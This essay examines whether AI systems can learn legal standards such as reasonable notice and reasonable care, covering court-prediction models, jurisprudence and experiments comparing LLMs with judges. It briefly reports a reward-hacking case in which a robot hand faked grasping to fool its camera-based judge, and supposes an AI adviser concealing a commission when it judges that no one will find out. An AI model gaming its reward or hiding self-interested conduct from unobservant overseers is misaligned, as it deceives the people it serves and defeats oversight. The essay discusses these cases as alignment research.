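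Niblett (2018) reported more favorably that machine learning vastly outperforms the length-of-service rules of thumb that employers and lawyers use. The two findings may be compatible. Dahan and colleagues' straight line was fitted to the awards, so it already had the best starting figure and slope, unlike a common rule of thumb such as one month per year of service. Much of machine learning's gain over rules of thumb could come from getting those two numbers right.

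### A driver with no clear years of service

Suppose a 35-year-old has driven for a ride-hailing app on and off for six years. She was active in 30 of the 72 months, often drove for a competitor on the same evening, and worked about as many hours in total as a full-time employee does in a year. The company closes her account without warning. If "years of service" means time since she signed up, the invented formula gives 1 + 3.6 − 0.5 = 4.1 months' notice. If only active months count, she has 2.5 years of service and the result is 2.0 months. If service is measured in full-time equivalents, she has one year and the result is 1.1 months.

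The training cases cannot settle which count is right if nearly all of them concern people with one employer and a starting date. It must also be decided first whether the driver has any right to reasonable notice, because independent contractors generally have none. Canadian courts extend the right to "dependent contractors", self-employed people who rely heavily on one client, but the driver's work for a competitor weakens her claim to be one. Researchers using a Blue J model of a similar American question, whether gig workers are employees, concluded that no single answer would fit a platform's whole workforce. TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Predicts Worker Classification in the Gig Economy* (2021) quotes their view that the inquiry has to consider the conditions of different kinds of workers, such as those who work part time, for competitors or through assistants.

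Markou sees a general limit in cases like this. He accepts that machine learning can plausibly model how appeals and repeated litigation correct past errors, a process he compares to the way a neural network learns. He argues that it cannot model how a court extends an existing category to cover something new, where the court may depart from precedent while applying it. The formula is a clear example, since the driver's facts cannot be entered until someone has redefined "service". It is less clear whether the limit applies to a model that reads ordinary language.

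### Models that read the cases

A large language model works from text, so nobody has to reduce a case to a table first. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which can include statutes, judgments and textbooks. The loss is again cross-entropy, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gets good at predicting the sentences of notice judgments has learned a lot about how judges describe a job and what awards tend to follow. However, the loss rewards predicting a dissent as much as predicting the majority opinion, and predicting an overruled case as much as a current one.

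Developers can then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labeled decisions, with the facts of each case as input and the outcome as the answer. A few hundred examples can be enough for a narrow task, because the model can already handle the language. Many systems also use retrieval, in which a search program finds decisions similar to the case a user describes and adds them to the model's input, without changing any weights. The quality of the answer then depends on the search. A search for text that resembles the driver's story may return cases about drivers' injuries, when the helpful precedent is about a freelance sales agent.

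The first attempts to predict reasonable notice had modest results. In *The Gap Between Deep Learning and Law*, Lam and Dahan (2020) gave written case summaries to language models that were small by today's standards. The best, a general-purpose model, predicted a notice period within two months of the award 69 percent of the time. Versions adapted to the legal domain did worse.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on fifteen years of US Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments. The model correctly predicted 82 percent of case outcomes and 74 percent of individual votes in the term that began in October 2024. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that outcomes it rated 75 percent likely happened about 75 percent of the time. Anyone relying on a learned standard can use calibrated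 probabilities to distinguish cases where past decisions give a firm answer from those where they don't.

Still, the model could be this accurate without having learned a legal standard. Stiglitz describes it as learning the justices' personalities, preferences and commitments. He also trained a twin model without the oral arguments. It did notably worse, especially on Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, though the arguments hardly helped with Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Cases decided in June were the easiest to predict, at 90 percent accuracy, although observers regard them as the term's most complex. Stiglitz attributes this to the cases' tendency to divide the justices along familiar lines, including ideological ones.

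A language model has one clear advantage for the driver: it can take her history as she tells it, find cases on dependent contractors, and suggest reasons for counting her service one way or another. Markou's limit therefore does not restrict what the model can write. But if no court has yet chosen between counting from her sign-up date and counting her active months, there is no outcome to train or test the suggestion against.

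### What the outcomes leave out

George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why the disputes that reach a judgment are not a random sample. Suppose a dismissed employee claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. If both sides think she has a 90 percent chance of winning, she should accept any offer above $70,000 and the employer should be willing to pay up to $110,000, so they have every reason to settle. They go to trial only if her estimate of her chances is more than 40 percentage points higher than the employer's:

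> (her estimate − employer's estimate) × $100,000 > $40,000

The parties are unlikely to disagree that widely when the law plainly favors one side. They are more likely to do so in close cases, where a small difference in how they read the facts changes the expected winner. Priest and Klein concluded that each side's win rate in litigated cases tends toward 50 percent if both sides have similar amounts at stake.

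Researchers had mostly tested Priest and Klein's idea by counting who won, but a 50 percent win rate could also come from an equal mix of sure winners and sure losers. Stiglitz instead used his model's predicted probabilities that the Supreme Court would reverse the lower court. These clustered a little above 50 percent, with few sure losers, which largely supports Priest and Klein. But the Supreme Court chooses its own cases, so the pattern could be different in ordinary trial courts.

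Most of the cases used to train a learned standard therefore lie near the boundary between lawful and unlawful conduct. This helps locate the boundary but is less useful for the many people whose cases are clear, because few of the training cases resemble theirs. Training only on judgments can also hide how people fare outside court, because the model has no information about settlements. Dahan and colleagues found no significant correlation between an employee's gender and the notice awarded, but about 74 percent of their claimants were men. They suggest that women may be readier to accept low offers, and they cite research on negotiated severance in which women received about 1.5 to 1.7 months less than comparable men.

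Outcomes also depend on which judge decides the case. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. The French civil code lists factors for the judge to consider but sets no weights or presumptions. Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts from each judgment and other models to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Models trained on a single judge's rulings beat a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many. The best single-judge model had an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 92.85 percent, compared with 82.63 percent for the general model.

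The best score probably exaggerates the effect, because a judge who nearly always chooses the mother is easy to predict, and courts chose the mother in 67 percent of all the rulings. Zambrano's finding that a model trained on one judge's rulings did not work well for other judges is better evidence, though judges in different cities may also hear different kinds of cases. Dahan and colleagues mention a starker example from the United States, where researchers predicted asylum decisions with 80 percent accuracy using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality.

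Training with cross-entropy loss averages out differences between judges. If one judge always orders shared residence on certain facts, another never does, and they hear equal numbers of such cases, the loss is lowest when the model predicts shared residence with a probability of 0.5. That is the right forecast for a parent who does not yet know which judge will hear the case, but it describes neither judge's understanding of the law. No court has adopted this average, although it could be called fairer than either judge, and it cannot be used to decide where the child should live.

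The outcome of a case does not show why the court reached it. A database would record *Goodman* as a win for the railroad, which fits both Holmes's rule that a driver must get out and look and Cardozo's narrower reading. If one model learned Holmes's rule and another learned Cardozo's, they could predict the outcome of *Goodman* equally well and still disagree about *Pokora*.

In the notice cases, age and length of service are hard to separate for a similar reason: people with long service are usually older. Dahan and colleagues cite Thornicroft's finding, in *Severance Pay and the Older Worker*, that each decade of age added 0.75 months of notice. In their own data, adding age to length of service reduced the median error only from 2.25 months to 2.18. A model could shift some of the weight from age to service and fit the past awards almost as well, but its prediction for a 58-year-old with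 two years of service would be quite different.

Even the number of months awarded can combine ordinary notice with compensation for the employer's conduct. After a 1997 Supreme Court of Canada decision, courts compensated employees dismissed in bad faith by lengthening the notice period, usually by one to four months, until the Court changed the approach in 2008. A 14-month award from 2003 might therefore consist of 11 months of notice and three for bad faith.

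Language models can reduce this problem because they can read the judge's reasons as well as the result. But the reasons need interpreting too, as Cardozo's treatment of Holmes's opinion showed. The judge also writes up the facts after reaching a decision and tends to dwell on those that support it, so a model that does well on facts taken from judgments may do worse on a client's own account.

### Holmes's prophecies and Hart's objection

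Holmes supplied a theory for such models long before anyone could build one. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he asked what the law looks like to a "bad man", who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to avoid trouble with the courts, and so wants to know what they are likely to do to him. Holmes held that lawyers study the same question, and he defined "the law" as prophecies of what courts will do in fact. Stiglitz recalls that Holmes compared law books to "sibylline leaves", the scattered pages of an ancient prophetess.

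The cross-entropy loss comes close to putting this theory into mathematics, because it measures only how well a set of predictions matched what the courts did. If Holmes was right, then a model with a low enough loss on new cases has learned the law, and it is meaningless to ask what reasonable notice "really" requires beyond that. The theory appeals to someone advising a client because it makes legal advice testable and explains why a lawyer should care that judges follow length of service more closely than *Bardal* suggests.

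Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* that a judge cannot see the law as a prediction of what courts will do. A judge setting notice for the 55-year-old with 20 years of service cannot discover what the law requires by predicting her own award, because she can make any prediction come true by awarding that amount. She needs a reason to choose 14 months over ten, and she looks to the *Bardal* factors for one. Hart added that outsiders can predict courts because judges regard rules as standards they ought to follow. Zambrano's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since some of the regularity comes from the habits of individual judges.

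Since *Erie*, federal judges applying state law have often had to predict how the state's highest court would rule on a point it has not decided. A judge may also look at what her colleagues have awarded in similar cases, because treating like cases alike is a reason for a decision, and a model could help her do that. Hart's objection still applies in both situations, because the state's highest court cannot settle the point by predicting its own ruling, and the judge who consults her colleagues' awards still has to decide whether to follow them.

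The objection does not apply to predicting rulings. An insurer's lawyer deciding how much to offer needs a forecast, as Holmes's bad man did. The objection also has little force against using a learned standard to guide a self-driving car, or any other AI, because a court, not the car, will judge the driving. But Hart separately complained that Holmes had neglected the person who is willing to do what the law requires and only wants to know what that is. A car built for such a person would take reasonable care even on a road where nobody would ever sue, so a forecast of lawsuits would be the wrong thing to train it on.

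Hart's objection applies fully when the model's output is itself the ruling. The figure of 14.5 months then no longer predicts a court's award, because no court will make one. It still estimates what past judges would have done, but its accuracy as a forecast is not enough to justify imposing it on the employee. Comparing predictions with outcomes would also stop being a useful test of the model. If its own rulings became the new outcomes in the database, its predictions would match them almost perfectly, however bad the rulings were.

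## Applying a learned standard before anyone acts

Nay's case for learned standards starts from a problem in machine learning. A developer who trains an AI with rewards would have to put a value on every action in every situation the AI might meet, which Nay describes as a list of states, actions and values. Nobody can fill in more than a small part of that list, so the developer trains the AI on a sample of situations and relies on it to choose well in the rest. It may choose badly, because the reward only roughly matches what people want. Nay cites an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while a person judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward.

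People who write contracts have a similar problem because they cannot foresee everything that might happen. They leave gaps and rely on standards to fill them. A contract that requires delivery within a "reasonable" time still works when a flood closes the port, even if neither side thought of floods. Nay treats a user's instructions to an AI as an incomplete contract of this kind. In a 2025 restatement, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, he calls standards "modular, reusable abstractions", meaning that developers could build the same idea of reasonableness into many systems.

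Nay's main example is fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that the law imposes on people such as investment advisers and company directors, who have more power or knowledge than those they serve. Suppose an AI adviser finds two funds that suit a client equally well, but one pays the adviser's owner a commission, and the client's agreement doesn't cover commissions. Nay quotes the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, who explains that all gains connected with the relationship belong to the client unless the parties specifically agree otherwise. An adviser who can't keep a secret commission has a reason to disclose it and ask for consent. An AI that had learned the duty from decided cases could do the same without being given a rule about commissions. To train it, a developer could turn each past decision into an example that records the situation, the available choices, what the adviser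 did and whether the court found a breach.

Nay also wants law to protect people other than the user. A passenger late for a flight would like the car to go faster than is safe for others on the road. Nay warns that, all else being equal, an AI that serves one person better is likely to be less safe for society. He would therefore use public law, such as the duty to drive at a reasonable speed, to teach the AI what not to do.

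For people, a rule takes more effort to write than a standard but less to follow, because they must work out what a standard requires each time. Nay argues that this changes with an AI. Instilling a standard takes a lot of effort, since someone has to gather the data, train the model and check the result, but using it then takes little, because one model covers many situations that nobody listed. An if-then rule needs no training data, but it fails in situations its author did not consider.

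Nay concludes from this that, for an AI, standards "do not require adjudication for implementation and resolution of meaning". The AI learns them from judicial opinions, regulatory guidance and what he calls "norms of application". Nay is claiming both that an AI can apply a standard without adjudication and that the standard's meaning can be settled without it, and the second claim is much harder to defend.

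### What Nay reserves for people

Nay's limit is that only democratic government should set new precedent, which he defines much more broadly than lawyers do. His definition includes proposing and enacting legislation, issuing agency rules, publishing judicial opinions and systematically enforcing the law. An AI that decided who was liable for a crash would clearly breach this limit. A network of roadside cameras that fined drivers whenever a learned standard rated their speed unreasonable would probably breach it too, even if every driver could appeal to a judge, because it would be enforcing the law systematically.

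Nay's approach depends on this limit. He describes law as both an engine and a camera because it shapes what people do and records what they want. If AI systems wrote the precedents, a model trained on them would be learning from the output of other models, and the law would no longer be good evidence of human values. Nay also worries about indirect influence, citing research showing that the order of search results can change how undecided voters intend to vote. He says AI must not corrupt the process that makes the law it learns from.

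Still, governments and companies would have to adopt this limit as a policy, because nothing in the technology confines a learned standard to the role Nay chose for it.

The 2025 restatement repeats the limit almost word for word but changes the aim. The original article proposed embedding legal concepts and standards in AI generally, whereas the restatement refers to "specialized Legal AI and Regulatory AI systems". By then Nay was founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance, so he has a financial interest in the claim that machines can learn legal standards well enough to use them. That is a reason to prefer other people's tests of how well such systems work, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

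### When a learned standard is worth its cost

In 1992, Kaplow analyzed the economics of the older choice between a rule and an ordinary standard. Usually, rules cost more to create and standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the law applies. If a situation arises only twice, a legislature that spends a year working out a rule for it wastes most of that effort.

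Invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose a rule costs 100 to make and 1 each time someone uses it, and a standard costs 20 to make and 5 per use. A learned standard costs 150 to build, because of the data, training and checking, but only 0.1 per use. After *n* uses, the total costs are:

> rule: 100 + *n*
>
> standard: 20 + 5*n*
>
> learned standard: 150 + 0.1*n*

| Uses | Rule | Standard | Learned standard |
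|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 70 | 151 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 152 |
| 27 | 127 | 155 | 152.7 |
| 56 | 156 | 300 | 155.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,020 | 250 |

The rule and the ordinary standard cost the same after 20 uses. The learned standard becomes cheaper than the ordinary standard after about 27 uses and cheaper than the rule after about 56.

These figures assume that the developer trains the model once. If changes in the law require retraining at a cost of 30 a year, a learned standard used 20 times a year falls another 12 behind the rule every year, because it saves only 18 (20 × 0.9). It would need at least 34 uses a year for the savings to exceed the cost of retraining. Compared with the ordinary standard, it still saves 68 a year after retraining (98 − 30), which recovers the extra building cost of 130 in just under two years.

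The comparison slightly favors the rule because it leaves out the cost of updating it, which legislatures also have to do. If amendments cost an average of 20 a year, the rule costs 40 a year to maintain and use, while the learned standard costs 32. That saving of 8 a year makes up the learned standard's initial disadvantage of 50 in a little over six years.

Mistakes add to the cost of both the rule and the learned standard. Suppose the rule gives a bad result one time in ten, as a fixed speed limit might in fog, and the learned standard does so one time in twenty. If each bad result costs 10, mistakes add 1 per use to the cost of the rule and 0.5 to the cost of the learned standard. Without retraining, the learned standard now becomes cheaper than the rule after 36 uses instead of 56. With retraining, it is still slightly more expensive at 20 uses a year if nobody amends the rule, as originally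 assumed, because it saves 28 and retraining costs 30.

Nay's argument is most persuasive for driving, where cars might consult the model millions of times a day, so the cost of building and retraining it hardly matters. The argument is weaker for a standard that comes up a dozen times a year. Such a standard is also likely to have few past cases, so the developer would pay nearly the full cost for a model trained on little data.

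Better legal search and prediction tools can provide some of the benefit at lower cost. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that they make standards less uncertain, and so reduce their main disadvantage compared with rules. If such tools cut the cost of using the ordinary standard from 5 to 2, and somebody else has already paid to develop them, a rule becomes worthwhile only after 80 uses instead of 20. Courts would still adapt the standard to new facts, and people could better predict what the courts would do. This would not help a self-driving car unless it could act on the predictions itself, but it may be enough for many human users.

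### Microdirectives and the legal singularity

Other scholars want machines to supply the law's commands directly. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, which later appeared in the Indiana Law Journal (2017), predict that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would enact only a goal. Machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios" and send each person the command that fits her situation, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective. For example, a driver might see a speed limit on her dashboard that changes with the weather, the traffic and her own experience. The limit would be as exact as a rule but, like a standard, would fit the circumstances.

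A microdirective need not come from past cases at all, because the machine can calculate it from the goal. The difficulty is that a goal such as "safe and efficient travel" doesn't determine the calculation. Suppose a million drivers each travel ten miles in fog, with these invented crash figures:

| Speed | Minutes per trip | Serious crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 10 | 12 |
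| 50 mph | 12 | 6 |
| 40 mph | 15 | 3 |

Slowing everyone from 60 to 50 adds two million minutes of travel time and prevents six crashes, or about 333,000 minutes per crash prevented. Slowing them from 50 to 40 adds another three million minutes and prevents three more crashes, or a million minutes per crash prevented. The right command is 60 if preventing a serious crash is worth 200,000 minutes of other people's time, 50 if it is worth 500,000, and 40 if it is worth two million. Better data on fog and crashes would improve the table but would not determine which of these values to use.

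A legislature could enact the value along with the goal, and the machine would then be carrying out a political decision. Legislatures usually avoid setting a value on injuries, and the words "reasonable and prudent" let them do so. If the legislature did not choose, the engineers would have to. Hart's point about unfinished aims applies here too, but now a single choice left open by the legislature would affect every driver at once. Courts usually do not have to put a number on such a tradeoff, because they can hold that a particular driver went too fast in a particular fog and leave other cases for later.

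The second program comes from Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023), which is also the source of the accuracy figure for Blue J's tax model. They foresee that practically every legal question could one day be answered instantly. Alarie used the phrase "legal singularity" in a 2016 article, where he predicted that disputes over the legal consequences of agreed facts would become rare. People would still argue about whether a traffic light was red, but once they knew the facts, they would know who was liable.

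The idea is plausible because most legal questions are already easy for an expert, and people find them hard mainly because experts are expensive. A tenant who could find out in a few seconds that her landlord must return her deposit would be better off, and so would the courts, which would have one fewer case to hear. A system could answer a very large share of legal questions without dealing with a hard one. Extending it to practically all questions is a problem, because the remaining ones include those that courts use to develop the law.

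Both programs go further than Nay. He wants the AI to follow a standard that people continue to make, and he describes law as a repeated process in which some people write specifications, others interpret them in new circumstances, and everyone revises the result. A microdirective binds the driver who receives it, and the machine determines its content, so this is lawmaking on Nay's definition even if a legislature chose the goal. Timothy Endicott and Karen Yeung have objected to such commands on rule-of-law grounds. The legal singularity is closer to Nay's position because its answers could remain forecasts that a court may reject. But if nearly every question already had an accepted answer, courts would seldom have the chance to reject one, and people would have little left to interpret or revise.

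### Where past cases run out

Nay's claim about resolving meaning is easiest to test with a situation the old cases could not have covered. Many American states forbid drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 88 feet a second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to react travels 132 feet before braking. Someone who follows at 15 feet cannot avoid hitting the car in front if it stops suddenly, and a court will readily blame him.

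Now suppose two trucks have brakes linked by radio. When the first truck brakes, the second starts to brake a tenth of a second later, having traveled less than nine feet. Driving close together saves fuel because the second truck meets less air resistance. Is 30 feet a reasonable gap?

A model trained on thousands of rear-end collision cases has no decision in its training data that answers this question. The cases are equally consistent with a rule that drivers must keep the distance that is normal on the road and a rule that they must leave enough room to stop. Both rules gave the same results as long as every driver was human, but they give different results for the trucks. Which rule the model applies will depend on incidental details of its design and training that have nothing to do with what any court decided.

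The model may still be confident. If its training data record only the speed and the gap, it cannot distinguish a truck with linked brakes following at 30 feet from a reckless driver, and it may give a 99 percent probability of negligence. Even if its probabilities are well calibrated for ordinary collisions, that does not show they are reliable for trucks with linked brakes. A language model would at least have the linked brakes in its input, and would probably identify stopping distance as what matters. It might also identify the difficulty for a motorist who needs to cross between the trucks to reach an exit. But if no court has weighed that difficulty against the saving in fuel, the model cannot learn from past cases how much it counts.

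The AI can then either give an answer that no court has given or wait for a court to decide. Waiting is possible for linked trucks, because they can keep the old following distance and burn more fuel until someone with authority decides. In 2017 the Texas and Georgia legislatures settled the question in their states, as Nay would want, by changing their laws on following distance to accommodate vehicles with linked braking systems. A model could learn the answer only after they had done so.

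Nay's text supports the narrower reading of his claim. In a footnote to the original article, he distinguishes legal standards from philosophical guidelines because legal standards have, at least in theory, an "objective" resolution, which comes from a court opinion. If that is what makes legal standards better than ethical theories for training AI, the advantage disappears in cases that no court has resolved. An AI can apply a standard without adjudication, and it can rely on a meaning that earlier adjudication has settled. But it cannot settle the meaning itself, although its own reading takes effect if nobody stops it from acting.

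The objection applies to cases where competent lawyers would disagree, so it doesn't rule out applying precedent altogether. Every case is new in some respect, but most differences don't matter, and everyone concerned would agree on that. The color of a car, for example, has never been a reason for or against liability. Linked brakes do matter, because they remove the fact that made close following dangerous. Horty's model of precedent gives a stricter test, under which past cases settle a matter only if one of the possible decisions would reverse an existing ranking of reasons. Many cases that this test leaves open will still seem obvious to any lawyer, and a learned standard will usually be right about those.

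A deeper reply draws on Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who succeeded Hart at Oxford. Dworkin argued that the law usually has a right answer even in hard cases. In his view, a judge has to find the reading that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. He imagined a judge, Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who could do this for the whole legal system. If Dworkin was right, the law on linked trucks existed before anyone ruled on it, and a capable enough model might discover it.

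This helps Nay only in part. Training on outcomes rewards a model for fitting past decisions, which is the first half of Hercules's work. Both readings of the collision cases fit those decisions perfectly, so the choice between them depends on which is morally better, and outcomes alone cannot show whether the model has chosen well. A language model can write a moral argument for its reading, perhaps a good one, but whether people should have to accept it is a separate question. Dworkin's theory concerns what the right answer is, and a trucking company that disagreed with Hercules could still expect to take the matter to court.

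Nay's best reply is the practical point that an AI driving a car must choose its speed and following distance before a court can rule on them. Its designers can give it a rigid rule, a learned standard or nothing. In a situation that nobody foresaw, a system trained on thousands of judgments about careful driving will probably do better than one that follows only a numerical limit. Human drivers have always acted on a learned standard too, subject to later correction by a court.

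This reply succeeds as a defense of using learned standards to guide an AI's conduct. Experiments would have to show whether a learned standard does better than a rule in unforeseen situations, but the argument doesn't require the standard to be right every time. The reply also gives up the stronger claim that a learned standard can determine what the law means. A driver's guess about what is reasonable has never counted as the meaning of "reasonable", however sensible it was, and drawing on more data doesn't give a machine's guess any more authority.

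The comparison with human drivers also has a weakness, because drivers make different guesses and a million cars with the same model would all act on the same one. When a new question arises, some drivers leave a large gap and others a small one, and the resulting accidents and lawsuits let courts compare the results. A shared model's guess could also affect the law through custom, because courts treat the usual practice in a trade as evidence of reasonable care. Cardozo did something similar when he asked what drivers actually do at railroad crossings. If nearly every truck kept a 30-foot gap because one model recommended it, a court could take 30 feet to be normal. Nay's plan to train models partly on "norms of application" would then feed the model's own guess back into its training.

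Courts don't have to accept an industry's custom as reasonable care. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners had not adopted radios either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade may lag behind what care requires. A court could likewise find that a model fell short of reasonable care even if every manufacturer used it.

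### Knowing the law and following it

People who work on AI safety have raised a different objection to Nay's reason for teaching AI the law. Nay hopes that an AI that understands legal standards will be less likely to misread what people want. His critics think any highly capable AI will understand the law anyway, since it learns from text that includes statutes, judgments and legal commentary. They think the hard part is getting the AI to care about what it understands. An adviser with no interest in being loyal, for example, won't serve a client better by learning more about fiduciary duty.

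Being able to predict what courts will do doesn't ensure that someone will obey the law. Holmes's bad man studies the law closely, but only to get as close to breaking it as he can, or to break it where nobody will sue. A model that predicts courts accurately would help him as much as it would help a good man. An AI adviser could use its learned standard to decide that it must disclose a commission to its client, or to estimate the chance that the client will ever find out.

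The law deals with this in people partly by threatening them with punishment. Nay cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that courts can rely on most people's wish to stay out of jail, whereas a robot will respond to a sanction only if its algorithms take the sanction into account. But Nay's project doesn't cover enforcing the law against AI. He argues that even if nobody can enforce the law, an AI can still use it to interpret incomplete instructions. That is a fair answer for an AI that is trying to carry out its instructions, but the critics are asking how to build one.

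A defender of Nay can say that specifying what an AI should do and getting it to do it are both unsolved problems, and that progress on one is useful even without progress on the other. An AI that wanted to be loyal would still need to know what loyalty requires when two clients' interests conflict. Some of that knowledge is hard to find in published text because it consists of habits lawyers learn in practice. This defense has weakened as models have improved at legal work, because less of the risk now comes from ignorance of the law.

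If general training already teaches a model most of the law, as the critics argue, developing a learned standard would cost less than the 150 in the invented example. If checking and adapting the model cost only 30, the learned standard would be cheaper than a rule from the start and cheaper than an ordinary standard from the third use. So if the critics are right, companies are more likely to use learned standards, but there is less reason to think that using them will make AI safe.

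It also affects what developers should test. Nay proposes that anyone who claims that an AI has an advanced capability should have to show that its legal understanding is equally advanced. An exam on fiduciary law would show whether the AI adviser can identify its duty to disclose the commission. To find out whether it will actually do so, the developer has to offer it a commission in a realistic setting, with no sign that anyone is checking, and see what it tells the client.

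## How learned standards perform when tested against people

To test a learned standard, a researcher has to decide what counts as a right answer. Some experiments compare a model's answers with legal doctrine, and others compare them with the decisions of real judges. Where a jury would apply the standard, it may be better to compare them with the opinions of ordinary people. In a contract dispute, the best comparison may be with what the parties agreed. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another, since judges do not always follow doctrine and most people have never studied it.

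The main experiments have used general-purpose language models that were not fine-tuned on the standard in question, so the results show how much law such models learn in ordinary training. A model fine-tuned on decided cases could do better or worse.

### A war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case came in four versions, in which a precedent either supported or went against the lower court's decision and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic for legally irrelevant reasons.

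The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had wrongly expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's personal characteristics. When 91 students at elite American law schools decided the same case, they followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's characteristics.

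*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o behaved like the students. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Various prompts failed to make it decide more like the human judges, and Posner and Saran concluded that it was "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

So GPT-4o agreed with the law professors' understanding of doctrine and disagreed with the judges. But Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately used a weak precedent, which a court may properly give little weight. GPT-4o's strong response to it was therefore not clearly the better legal judgment.

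The human sample is also small. With about 15 judges for each defendant, a difference of 45 points amounts to seven judges, and a moderate effect of the precedent could easily have gone unnoticed in a group that size. All the participants, human and machine, decided a single case, so running the model many more times would not show how it handles other disputes.

### A rule and a standard for the same accident

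A later experiment bears more directly on learned standards because it had some judges apply a rule and others a standard. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident connected to more than one state. The judges had to work out which state's law applied. Some used a traditional rule, which applies the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The others used a modern standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

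Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the old place-of-accident rule constrained judges more than the modern standard did, although critics had long predicted that the standard would let judges decide as they pleased. They also found at best weak evidence that the law affected judges' decisions at all, and no sign that judges favored the more sympathetic party. In a summary for the website Conflict of Laws, they added that judges showed some bias toward plaintiffs under both tests, and that judges who should have applied the standard tended to follow the old rule instead.

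Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on the same case. The model reached the legally correct result 100 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the judges. It was equally consistent under the rule and the standard. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Judges choosing between two states' laws by tossing a coin would be right half the time, close to the observed 52 percent. With 61 judges, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 65 percent. Spamann and Klerman's summary suggests, however, that many judges were consistently applying the wrong test, rather than guessing or misapplying the right one. A judge who went by the place of the accident would be counted wrong every time the standard required the other state's law.

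Errors are also harder to define under a standard than under a rule. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. The rule leaves no such discretion, because where an accident happened is a plain fact. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore a clear success under the rule, but under the standard it shows only that the model always chose the answer the researchers believed doctrine required.

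That is still useful evidence, especially for anyone who wants an AI to apply settled doctrine without mistakes. But a model that had reduced "most significant relationship" to a rigid checklist would also have scored 100 percent. To tell the difference, a researcher could change the facts in steps, moving one party's home and then the other's, until the connections to the two states were evenly balanced. A model that had learned the standard should become less certain as the case became closer.

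### The official story

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner explained the pattern in a public lecture in April 2026 by saying that AI trains on the "official story" of law. This is the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, which leaves out the motives and institutional pressures that also affect decisions.

The war crimes experiment shows how large the gap can be. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Anyone who learned the law from those reasons would think that the precedent mattered and the defendant's characteristics did not. GPT-4o decided as if it had learned this, and so did the law students, who also learn mostly from published opinions. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by changing what a model trains on.

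Suppose a developer trained a model on the same 31 decisions using only a table of facts and outcomes, as Dahan and colleagues did with notice periods. The model would predict the result from the defendant's character, not from the precedent. A standard learned from what the judges wrote would lead to the opposite advice, even though it came from the same cases. Holmes's bad man, who cares only about what courts will do to him, needs the standard learned from outcomes. A developer who wants an AI to act lawfully would probably prefer the one learned from the judges' writing, even though it predicts outcomes less accurately.

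Posner suggested that the judges' departures from doctrine may be a strength. He pointed out that law students, too, apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His argument has some force when applying a rule strictly would defeat its purpose, as with Hart's driver who has a bleeding man in the car. A judge who sympathizes with that driver is responding to something the rule's makers would have wanted her to consider.

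The experiments give this argument little support. Spamann and Klöhn chose characteristics that were legally irrelevant, and a defendant whom judges disliked for them would have done better with GPT-4o. In the car accident case, the judges did not favor the sympathetic party, so mercy cannot explain why they departed from the law so often. The law school's account of the lecture mentions inconsistent outcomes and occasional factual or legal errors. Some departures from doctrine are surely wise, but an experiment that scores every departure as an error cannot identify them. Researchers would need independent assessors to read the judges' reasons and say which decisions they found justified, without knowing which answer doctrine supported.

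### What ordinary people call reasonable

Because juries usually decide whether someone took reasonable care, agreement with ordinary people may matter more on such questions than agreement with judges.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 language models from six companies to give a number for each of 25 situations that the law governs, or might govern, by a standard of reasonableness. The questions included how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, and how many weeks a building project may run past its completion date. Thirteen of the questions came from an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who found that people's idea of a reasonable amount usually falls between what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

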